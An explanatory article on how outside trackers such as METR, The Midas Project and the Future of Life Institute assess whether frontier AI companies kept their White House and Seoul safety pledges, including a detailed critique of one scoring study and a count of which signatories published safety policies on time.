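# Tracking whether frontier AI companies keep their safety commitments

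## The pledges companies made and who checks them

A frontier AI company develops general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best-known examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, debug software and explain a chemistry paper. This breadth also causes worry, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Since 2023 these companies have made voluntary promises to governments and the public to test their models for severe risks, set limits and act when a model reaches them. No government set up a body to check these promises, so non-profits, academics and a few individuals became trackers, who record or grade how far each company has kept them.

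### What a safety policy contains

Much of the checking starts from companies' safety policies, which explain how each company will assess and limit severe risks. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models, traces the idea to METR's own 2023 proposal. It counts twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025.

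The core of a safety policy is a conditional promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing (the threshold), the company will have a certain protection (the safeguard) in place before it goes further. In an invented example, a company has each new model try ten times to break into a replica of a hospital's computer network. Its policy reads: "If the model breaks in without human help in three or more of the ten attempts, we will not release it until a filter blocks requests for such attacks, and until an outside team has tried for two weeks to get round the filter and failed." The threshold is three break-ins out of ten, and the safeguard is the filter.

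Most real thresholds are vaguer than that. Microsoft describes its risk levels in words, arguing that the science is young and that it needs flexibility. xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, rely heavily on numerical test scores, which METR notes is unusual. Outsiders can check a numerical threshold, though it may measure the wrong thing or become outdated along with the test. A verbal threshold may describe the danger better, but it leaves the company to decide when a model has reached it.

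Some policies set more than one capability level. In the OpenAI policy that METR quoted in December 2025, a model that reaches "High" capability needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The second rule exists because a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it. The dangers that recur across the policies are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

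METR's list of common elements also includes security against theft, conditions for halting release or development, oversight of the policy, a procedure for revising it, and a schedule of tests. Another element, easily overlooked, is the promise to test in a way that draws out everything the model can do. The hospital threshold is useless if the company's engineers record no break-ins only because they gave the model poor tools and a badly worded instruction.

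### The Seoul commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House to safe, secure and transparent AI development (DailyAI, *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules*, 2024). The British government later named these commitments among the agreements that the next, more specific pledge built on.

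That pledge was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. The UK government announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul that it hosted with South Korea (*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Sixteen companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai). Four more joined later. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025, and the news service MLex (2025) named the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. DeepSeek is not among the signatories listed, but it joined sixteen other Chinese companies in a similar domestic pledge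 in December 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a short text. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, opens by committing each signatory to publish, by the next summit, in France, a safety framework (the text's term for a safety policy) focused on severe risks. This is the only duty with a deadline. In the next paragraph, the companies promise to follow general good practices, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated sound and pictures. The text then lists eight numbered commitments under three outcomes.

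Outcome 1 is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Under it they promise to:

- I. assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, with attention to how well the safeguards work as well as to what the model can do;
- II. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduce it, explain how they chose them, give specific examples, and monitor how close a model comes;
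- III. explain how they will find and apply the measures that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy);
- IV. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold;
- V. keep investing in their ability to do all of the above.

Outcome 2 is accountability, and it has a single commitment:

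- VI. adhere to commitments I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and enough resources.

Outcome 3 is transparency towards outsiders, including governments:

- VII. publish how they are implementing the commitments, unless publication would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, and share the more sensitive detail with "trusted actors" such as their home governments;
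- VIII. explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the policy and the company's adherence to it.

Commitment IV is the one that made headlines. Companies promise processes under which they continue to develop and deploy a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no measure can keep the risks below the thresholds. This pause pledge is strongly worded. It covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company whose competitors keep going. But its force depends on the company itself, which sets the threshold with input from "trusted actors", runs the assessment, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A company that sets its threshold very high can keep the promise without ever pausing.

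The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the definitions at the end describe as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory whose models trail the leaders can therefore argue that most of the eight commitments do not apply to it, though every signatory must publish a policy. The signatories also agreed, in the last sentence of the definitions, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which helps anyone who wants to check compliance.

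The deadline for the promise was the French summit, which *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, dates to 10 February 2025. The four late signatories first appeared on the British list only three days before that.

The governments and companies did not name a body in the text to check compliance. Commitment I has companies consider test results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate", and commitment VII mentions an "appointed body" that may receive confidential detail. But no clause gives these outsiders, or anyone else, the job of judging whether a company kept its promises, and none sets a penalty for failure. A company could fulfil commitment VIII by stating that no outsider reviews its adherence.

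The governments had some reason to doubt that companies would follow through. At an earlier summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the British AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in the government's press release and added that it would "obviously" need to be accompanied by other regulatory measures.

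### Five kinds of gap

A tracker who compares a company's record with its pledge can find five kinds of gap, each requiring different evidence. The invented company with the hospital test can illustrate all five.

1. *No policy published.* The company signs at Seoul and has put out nothing when the summit in France opens. To establish this a tracker needs the company's website and a calendar.

2. *A policy too thin to meet the pledge.* The company publishes ten pages on how seriously it takes cybersecurity, but nowhere describes the point at which it would hold a model back. Commitment II requires thresholds, so the document falls short. This takes judgement, and two fair-minded readers can disagree about how much detail a threshold needs.

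3. *A policy later weakened.* The company raises its threshold from three break-ins to eight, or changes "will not release" to "may delay release". A tracker needs the old version to see it. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why in public, so a revision is no breach in itself. What counts is whether the new wording still meets the commitments, and how much of the old promise has gone.

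4. *A policy not followed.* The system card, the report that a company publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards, records four break-ins out of ten, and the company releases the model with no filter. Here a tracker has to lay the policy beside the system card and check that the version of the policy in hand was in force on the day of release.

5. *Conduct that outsiders cannot verify.* The company reports two break-ins out of ten, and nobody else saw the tests. The figure may be perfectly accurate.

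The fifth gap is a lack of evidence, and it is the hardest to close from outside. A tracker who counts it as a broken promise is overclaiming. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index states that the institute's staff cannot independently verify company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. For example, they could not assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Commitment VII permits some of this non-disclosure, so a company can keep the pledge in full and still leave outsiders unable to confirm that it did.

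A simple count of broken promises would penalize the company with the most specific commitments and favor the one that promised least. A company with no policy cannot break one, and a company with a vague policy hardly can, while the company that wrote "three out of ten" gave critics a standard to measure it against. This is a reason to keep the five gaps separate.

### The trackers

The main trackers differ in which of these gaps they look for. METR stays closest to the documents. Besides its comparison of common elements, it has kept an index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, of the published policies and the signatories without one. METR states there that including a policy does not endorse its substance. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, also works from the published policies, but rates them.

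The Midas Project, a watchdog group, built the Seoul Commitment Tracker to check whether companies had kept the Seoul pledge. It announced the tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the pledge's deadline, in a press release that the Journal of Cyber Policy carried as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Zach Stein-Perlman, working alone, built two sites, a scorecard of companies' safety practices and an analysis of their tests for dangerous capabilities. He introduced both in AI Lab Watch's *i made a new safety scorecard*, where he called the second approximately the only analysis of those tests that he knew of. He last updated both sites in September 2025.

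These projects borrow from one another. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety policies, and part of the evidence, from SaferAI. It also builds on Stein-Perlman's list of the companies' safety research. Its own panel of experts, however, does all the grading. When two trackers agree about a company, they may have used the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than two separate investigations would give.

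| Tracker | Who runs it | What it checks | Form of output | Last known update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies | METR | Which of nine elements each published policy contains | Quotations side by side and summary tables, without grades | December 2025 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Midas Project | Whether signatories did what they promised at Seoul | Report card on each company | February 2025 (release) |
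| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | Quality of published safety policies as risk management | Ratings and a ranking | July 2026 |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Policies and conduct of nine companies in six domains | Letter grades from a panel of experts | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Companies' safety practices | Online scorecard | 15 September 2025 |
| AI Safety Claims Analysis | Zach Stein-Perlman | Companies' tests for dangerous capabilities and the claims they rest on them | Written analysis | 1 September 2025 |

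## Turning a pledge into yes-or-no questions

The pledge that companies made at the White House in July 2023 is ten months older than the Seoul commitments and much vaguer. Before checking whether a company kept it, a tracker has to decide what would count as keeping it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the pledge into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for 16 companies.

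### What the companies promised the White House

Seven companies signed in July 2023, and eight more signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, after it launched its own AI product. The three-page document contains eight commitments. Companies promise to red-team their models, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promise to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, to report publicly what their models can and cannot do, to study the risks to society, and to build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. None of the eight commitments requires a company to set a threshold or to hold a model back.

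The scope of the pledge changed between signings. The July text covered only models more powerful than any model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, that would have covered little or nothing at a company like Adobe. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model.

The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The Trump administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the voluntary commitments. It is less clear whether the companies still felt bound by them. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some of the 16 companies explicitly said after the 2024 election that they would stick to them.

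### Eight commitments, thirty questions

Wang and colleagues took each indicator from the wording of the pledge itself, so that they couldn't be accused of grading companies on promises the companies hadn't made. For each indicator, they wrote a criterion that says what a company has to show to score 1 rather than 0. Every indicator counts equally.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | One thing that earns a point |
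|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Internal tests that cover misuse, societal risks and national security |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | A lasting channel for giving the government non-public information |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% (explained below) | Access to the weights only for staff whose job requires it |
| Reports by outsiders | 2 | 34% | A reward scheme that covers flaws in the company's main AI system |
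| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | A tool that checks whether the company's system made a given picture |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Published results of tests for severe dangers, beyond toxicity and bias |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Work with a group that fights child sexual abuse material |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | AI training that is open to students and workers in general |

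Because each indicator has equal weight, commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting makes up 7/30 of the total, while the reward schemes make up only 2/30. Wang and colleagues also report averages that weight each commitment equally. With that weighting, Microsoft overtakes Google for third place, Meta moves slightly ahead of Amazon instead of tying with it, and the overall average drops from 53% to 49%.

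They give three reasons for the yes-or-no form: it breaks a broad promise into pieces that someone can decide, leaves less room for personal judgement, and focuses the scorer on a single line between pass and fail. They also concede that it loses information. A binary score can't show that a pledge is half done, as the expert panel's letter grades in the AI Safety Index can.

The reward schemes show how much a yes-or-no score can leave out. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review on the pledge's first anniversary, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch pointed out that the pledge is worded so loosely that a scheme excluding many problems with the models "arguably complies". He named Google, Microsoft and Meta as companies whose schemes technically met the commitment but left out jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).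 Wang and colleagues gave all three the point for including AI in an existing scheme. They also gave OpenAI both points, including one for extending its scheme to model issues, whereas Stein-Perlman said that the scheme excluded such issues, contrary to the pledge.

### One indicator from start to finish

In one sentence of the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. The sentence does not explain what it would mean to empower a trust and safety team, the group in a technology company that deals with abuse of its products. Wang and colleagues call all four parts of the sentence exceptionally broad and hard to judge, and they made an indicator for each.

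For the first, "empower trust and safety teams", they set a criterion with two parts. The company must explicitly name such a team, and its documents must show that the team has the resources or the authority to deal with risks like bias and misinformation. (There is a wobble here. The main text accepts resources "and/or" authority, while the table of criteria in the appendix asks for both.)

The researchers then collected blog posts, technical reports, system cards and policies by hand for every company. They also used a standard query to ask Perplexity, an AI search engine, what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and to request links. They read the linked documents themselves and used Perplexity only to supplement their manual search.

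Two of the authors then scored the indicator for all 16 companies independently, each supplying a source and a quotation. Where their scores differed, all four authors discussed the case and agreed on a final score. They refined the criteria as disagreements came up. This is sensible when the promise is so vague, but it also means that the evidence influenced the criteria used to judge it.

Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's trust and safety team conducts ethics reviews and impact assessments before a launch, and Inflection authorises its safety team to block malicious users. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee but failed because the scorers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. Microsoft's responsible AI council and Cohere's Responsibility Council did not count either. Apple had a Responsible AI team, but the scorers found nothing about its powers.

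This is a fair reading of the criterion, but it makes the score depend heavily on what a company calls its teams and how much it writes about them. OpenAI may well have had people with real power to stop abuse, but the two scorers gave it a zero because they found no description of them in its public documents.

Repeating this procedure for 30 indicators and 16 companies gives 480 scores. Wang and colleagues published every score with a justification, so readers can check and dispute any of them. Some of the scoring is uneven. One indicator is whether red-teaming covers every risk that the pledge lists. Google failed it because its tests did not cover the effects of tool use, where a model operates other software. Anthropic passed, with a justification that mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use.

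### The scores at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, so their results don't grade the companies' conduct after that date. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship at the time, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice of flagship is sometimes debatable. For Google they list Gemini 1.0, although Google was by then describing Gemini 1.5 as one of its most advanced models.

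The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, or four points, for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, reporting its models' capabilities, and publishing research on safety and on privacy. Every company got the point for reporting capabilities, as one would expect, since a company that sells a model wants people to know what it can do. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

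The clearest pattern is that members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than other companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry association in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. These six companies took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. A small part of this gap comes from the rubric, because forum membership by itself earned a company two points for information sharing. Without those two indicators, the averages would be about 73% and 42% (recalculated from the published scores, not figures in the paper), and the gap would shrink from 34 percentage points to about 30.

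Wang and colleagues also report that early signatories scored higher, with 69.0% for the July 2023 group compared with 44.6% for the September group. This mostly repeats the comparison between forum members and other companies, since the July group consists of the six forum members plus Inflection, which scored 36.7%. Neither comparison shows that the pledge made any company behave better, because companies that already tested their models and published the results would score well whether or not they had signed.

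The 92% average for watermarking needs the most care. Eight of the 16 companies, including Anthropic, Cohere and IBM, got full marks on the reasoning that a company can't break a promise about audio or pictures if its flagship model produces neither. This gave each of them four of the 30 possible points for doing nothing, which is more than a third of Inflection's total of eleven. It would have been cleaner to mark the indicators "not applicable" and leave them out. The good result isn't purely an artefact, because the eight companies that do make audio or pictures still averaged about 84%, with only Apple scoring zero.

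### Checking the scoring

Anyone using a rubric like this needs to know whether two people applying it would give the same answers. Before any discussion, the two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people answering yes or no by coin flip would agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

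kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Wang and colleagues don't report kappa, so this is an independent estimate. If each scorer said yes 53.3% of the time, the same rate as in the final scores, both would say yes by chance in 0.533 × 0.533 = 28.4% of cases and no in 0.467 × 0.467 = 21.8%, a total of 50.2%. The observed agreement was 75.6%, so kappa would be (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51. On the most common scale, this is "moderate" agreement, and "substantial" starts above 0.6. The assumed yes rate doesn't matter much. If both scorers had said yes 70% of the time, kappa would be 0.42, still moderate.

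So the questions are harder to decide than they look. The scorers differed on 117 answers, an average of seven per company, while OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one point. Discussion among the four scorers probably improved the final scores, but another team of four could easily have ranked Anthropic above OpenAI. The gap between the forum members and the rest is more secure. It is about ten points per company, and many disputed answers would have to be decided in the same direction to close it.

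A second check concerns the most prominent result, the average score for the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results section. They also report that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. If so, the other five can have at most two points each, or 10 of the 48 available, so the average can't be higher than 20.8%.

The detailed scores explain the discrepancy (again, this reconstruction isn't in the paper). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have two points each, and Amazon and Google have one each, for a total of eight. Eight of 48 is 16.7%, which rounds to the 17% in the abstract. But the appendix also gives Palantir all three points by default, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models, which raises the total to 11 of 48, or 22.9%. The text therefore counts Palantir among the eleven companies with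 zero, even though the table gives it the only perfect score. Both figures still appear in the fuller version with all the appendices and in the version that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings.

The better number is 17%, since it describes what companies showed about protecting weights. Leaving Palantir out would give 8 of 45, or 18%. In a smaller error of the same kind, the summary chart gives Scale AI a point that the appendix does not. The average in the abstract also varies, from 53% in the fuller version to 54% in the proceedings and 52% in the summary by Wang and colleagues on the publisher's website. These errors don't change the overall picture, but they suggest treating any difference of a few percentage points as noise. Releasing every score deserves credit, because readers could not have found the errors otherwise.

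### When a zero means silence

Wang and colleagues define a zero as the absence of adequate public documentation, so a company can receive one whether it did nothing or did everything but didn't disclose it. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company could in principle keep the other seven commitments, which account for 23 of the 30 indicators, without disclosing that it had.

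How much we can infer from a zero therefore depends on the promise. A scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws only works if outsiders know about it, so when eight companies score zero on that commitment, it's decent evidence that they had no real scheme. But a company has good reasons not to describe a programme for catching disloyal employees. Only Anthropic got that point based on a document, and it would be rash to conclude that Google had no such programme.

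Wang and colleagues reply that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because they made their promises publicly to the White House and have spoken in favour of transparency. The researchers accept that full openness about security could weaken it, and that a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government. But for every indicator on model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, which suggests that the others could say more without revealing much sensitive information. They add that the method is fair because each company controls its own score.

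This is a good argument for more disclosure and for scoring companies on it. But a score of zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise, because that would take an audit or some other form of inside access.

Points can also mislead in a company's favour. The scorers gave credit for a step towards a commitment even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although its platforms encrypt messages end to end, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it. The scorers also didn't count leaks or press reports, so even well-founded ones could not lower a score. Transformer's review cited one such report, from the Washington Post, that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o, an earlier model than the one scored, in one week.

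The scorers did not take companies' own verdicts at face value. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues credited that material under public reporting but not under information sharing, which they took to mean sharing more than what is already public.

### Asking the companies directly

When companies are silent about a commitment, the obvious step is to ask them. Melissa Heikkilä did this for MIT Technology Review in 2024, when the commitments were a year old. According to Wang and colleagues, she contacted the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, and less evidence on information sharing, reports by outsiders and public reporting. Her findings largely match those of Wang and colleagues.

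The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, sent a larger round of letters in December 2024. It asked companies what they had done about two pledges: the White House commitments and the AI Elections Accord, a February 2024 promise to combat deceptive AI content in elections. It requested an answer for each numbered commitment, with links.

Some of the replies contain information that a search of public documents had missed. Schrantz (2025), answering for Amazon, wrote that the company had worked with others on red-teaming methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Wang and colleagues had found no relevant evidence of external red-teaming at Amazon. Her sentence is some evidence, though it might not have met their criterion, which asks for a description of what the outside testers did.

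Inflection replied in a letter that it encrypts its model weights and that only authorised staff, who undergo additional background checks, can handle them. Wang and colleagues gave it zero on all three indicators for weights, which was correct under the scoring rules because Inflection sent the letter on 16 January 2025, two weeks after the cut-off for evidence. Inflection also admitted in the letter that it had no formal watermarking system yet, but under the same rules it automatically got full marks for watermarking because its models make no sound or pictures. If the letter is true, anyone who used the scores to find out what Inflection did about weights and watermarks would have been wrong about both.

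The method's weaknesses are that "if" and the freedom it gives companies to answer a different question. Microsoft, asked about both pledges, sent several pages on elections and nothing on the White House commitments. Palantir reasonably pointed out that most of the commitments concern kinds of models it does not focus on building. Google went through all eight commitments in order, but under information sharing it listed having signed the Seoul commitments, which is weak evidence that it kept an earlier pledge.

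The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (February 2025) rated companies on the elections accord using their own statements. According to its method note, staff assumed good faith and did not use outside information to verify the claims. Several signatories reported no progress, and the Brennan Center found that when companies did report some, independent observers often had no way to confirm it.

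The Brennan Center's *AI Elections Accord Evaluations* (2025) also treated silence more harshly than Wang and colleagues did. In one grid, a company that did not answer the letter is marked "Commitment not met" in the letter's row for all eight of the accord's commitments. The composite rating also drew on the company's other submissions, so the company could still be rated "met" on several commitments. Even so, a failure to reply is a poor basis for finding that a company did not keep a commitment.

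Wang and colleagues would prefer that companies provide such answers without being asked. They propose that each signatory publish a report, for instance six months after signing, on what it did about each commitment, and they cite a page where Anthropic already lists its commitments beside its actions. They also want future pledges to state what evidence would count as success and to fit each promise to the companies it covers. Pledges written this way would have spared the scorers much of the guessing about trust and safety teams, and the awkward case of Palantir's weights, though they would not settle whether a company's account of itself is true.

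## Which companies met the Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety policy by 10 February 2025 is the only part of the Seoul commitments a tracker can check without a rubric, by looking at the twenty companies' websites. On a generous count, eleven companies had published something around then. Nvidia followed within weeks, bringing the total to twelve, and it was still twelve in December 2025.

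That count includes a draft, though, and some policies without any thresholds. It also leaves out two documents that IBM and Samsung could present as their answer to the pledge. A stricter reader of the same policies could count only six.

### What counts as a published policy

In the text that AGORA reproduces, the signatories undertake to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework "focused on severe risks". The framework therefore has to be public by the deadline and deal with severe risks, rather than problems such as copyright or offensive chatbot replies. It should also show something the company has already done, so an excellent plan published on 9 February would fall short if the company had put none of it into practice.

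xAI is the hardest case, because it published a draft. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes a TechCrunch report that describes an eight-page document from February 2025. xAI promised in it to release an updated version within three months. When 10 May passed without one, The Midas Project pointed this out, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. (Both news reports place the draft at the Seoul summit, which had taken place the previous May. The February summit was the one in Paris.) The final version came out on 20 August 2025, six months after the draft.

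There is a decent case for counting xAI as having met the deadline. Under the Seoul text, companies are expected to change their approach over time, so every policy is provisional to some degree. OpenAI's policy still had "Beta" in its title when METR listed it beside xAI's draft. But a company can apply a beta version, and AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes xAI's draft as "not implemented". If that is right, xAI published a document by the deadline, but the document did not demonstrate that xAI had put a policy into practice.

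The final version was not clearly better than the draft. According to AI Lab Watch, the biggest change was that the August version dropped the draft's thresholds for the results of dangerous-capability tests. It still had limits on the model's behaviour, such as answering fewer than one in twenty requests on restricted topics. Companies pledged to set thresholds under Commitment II, so the draft, which was published on time, may have fitted the pledge better than the late final version.

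xAI has since published another policy, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026. In it xAI (2026) promises to proceed with the development, release or use of a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is close to the wording of commitment IV, although xAI's footnotes refer to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

IBM and Samsung also published documents, but METR puts neither on its list of policies. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, which METR notes is not a framework for managing severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or another device instead of in a data centre. METR mentions this framework separately and doesn't say whether it counts. A model small enough for a phone is unlikely to be among the most capable in the world, so even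 a thorough framework for on-device AI could leave open what Samsung would do with a frontier model.

The distinction between these two companies and the rest is not clear-cut. Cohere's policy is on the list, although METR observes that it emphasises risks in particular domains over catastrophic ones. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These do real harm, but they are very different from the biological weapons and automated AI research that dominate the other policies. IBM could reasonably question why its own document was left off the list when Cohere's was included.

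Another argument is that a company doesn't build frontier models. Under the Seoul definition, this may excuse a small developer from running expensive tests for dangers its models are too weak to pose, but not from publishing, since a company that considered itself out of scope could have declined to sign.

Such a company can also say in its policy when stricter rules will start. The start-up Magic did roughly this. In the policy that METR quotes, Magic names four dangers, including cyberattacks and models that copy themselves to other computers, and commits to developing detailed tests for them before it deploys "frontier coding models". METR has also written an example policy for others to adapt, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. Being behind the frontier is therefore a poor reason to have no policy, though it is a good reason to keep the policy short.

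### The report card and the list

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker assessed whether each of the original sixteen signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge, and graded the quality of each company's policy with a letter. According to the press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, ten of the sixteen had not fulfilled every component, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

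The tracker's author said the grades reflected the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. He told readers to treat the grades as one opinionated view and not to take them too seriously, and he planned to update them as companies released or changed their policies. The warning was sensible because a letter grade depends on which omissions the grader minds most, and there was no agreed standard.

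The ITU left out the warning when it included the tracker's results in its annual report on AI governance. It wrote that six firms had "fully met the commitments", four had partially complied and six had fallen short. This overstates what the first six did. The best of them got a B-, and The Midas Project found that the risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. "Fully met" can only mean that the six firms had each required component in some form.

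METR took the opposite approach with its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which links to the documents without grading or criticising them. A list like this is easier to defend than a report card and less likely to mislead someone who reads only the headline number. But it presents Anthropic's and Cohere's policies as if they were the same sort of thing. METR also had to use some judgement in deciding how to treat IBM, Samsung and xAI's draft.

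The two trackers disagree less than their formats suggest. An early copy of METR's list, from the first months of 2025, shows ten of the original sixteen signatories with a policy, if xAI's draft counts. The other six are Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai, IBM and Samsung. The Midas Project also gave six Fs, and it seems very likely that they went to the same six companies, although this is an inference from the matching numbers. If so, the trackers differ only on four companies, including Meta and xAI, that published something but did not do enough in The Midas Project's view.

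METR's comparison of the policies, which it updated in December 2025, allows a third test between a bare list and a grade. It records which elements each of the twelve policies contains, and three of those elements correspond closely to commitments II and IV:

- Nine policies set capability thresholds. Those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia do not.
- Nine give conditions for halting deployment. Those of Magic, Cohere and Nvidia do not.
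- Eight give conditions for halting development. Those of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI do not.

Only six companies have all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This tally is calculated from METR's table, and METR doesn't present it as a measure of compliance. They aren't the same six companies that passed The Midas Project's test, which Meta failed. METR records whether a policy contains a passage on the subject, and Meta's policy has one, in which Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk.

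A stricter grader will also look at how companies qualify such promises. Meta promised protection against hacking and theft only as far as it was "commercially practicable". Google wrote, in the version it published shortly before the Paris summit, that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, so a policy with such a clause may not fulfil the pledge, and a list of published documents isn't enough to decide whether it does.

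The count of six also describes only one point in time. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally. The institute did not make this criticism of the other two, G42 and Microsoft, but neither is among the nine companies it grades.

### Where the twenty signatories stand

The table below combines several records. METR's *Published company policies*, the newer version of its list, gives the history of Anthropic's policy, and Future of Life Institute (2025) gives exact dates for the versions that five companies had in force in late 2025. Many first publication dates are only the latest possible dates. "By August 2024" means that METR's first comparison, from that month, covered the policy. "By March 2025" means that the document appears in the March 2025 edition, in which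 METR (2025) counted twelve policies. For IBM and Samsung, it means that the document appears on the early copy of METR's list.

| Signatory | Document | First published | Latest known version | Status (date of evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, 2026 | Published (2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | By August 2024 | 2, April 2025 | Published (June 2026) |
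| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | By August 2024 | 3.0, September 2025 | Published (June 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, then Advanced AI Scaling Framework | February 2025 | 2, 2026 | Published (June 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, then Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | February 2025 as a draft, August 2025 as a final version | 30 June 2026 | Published (June 2026) |
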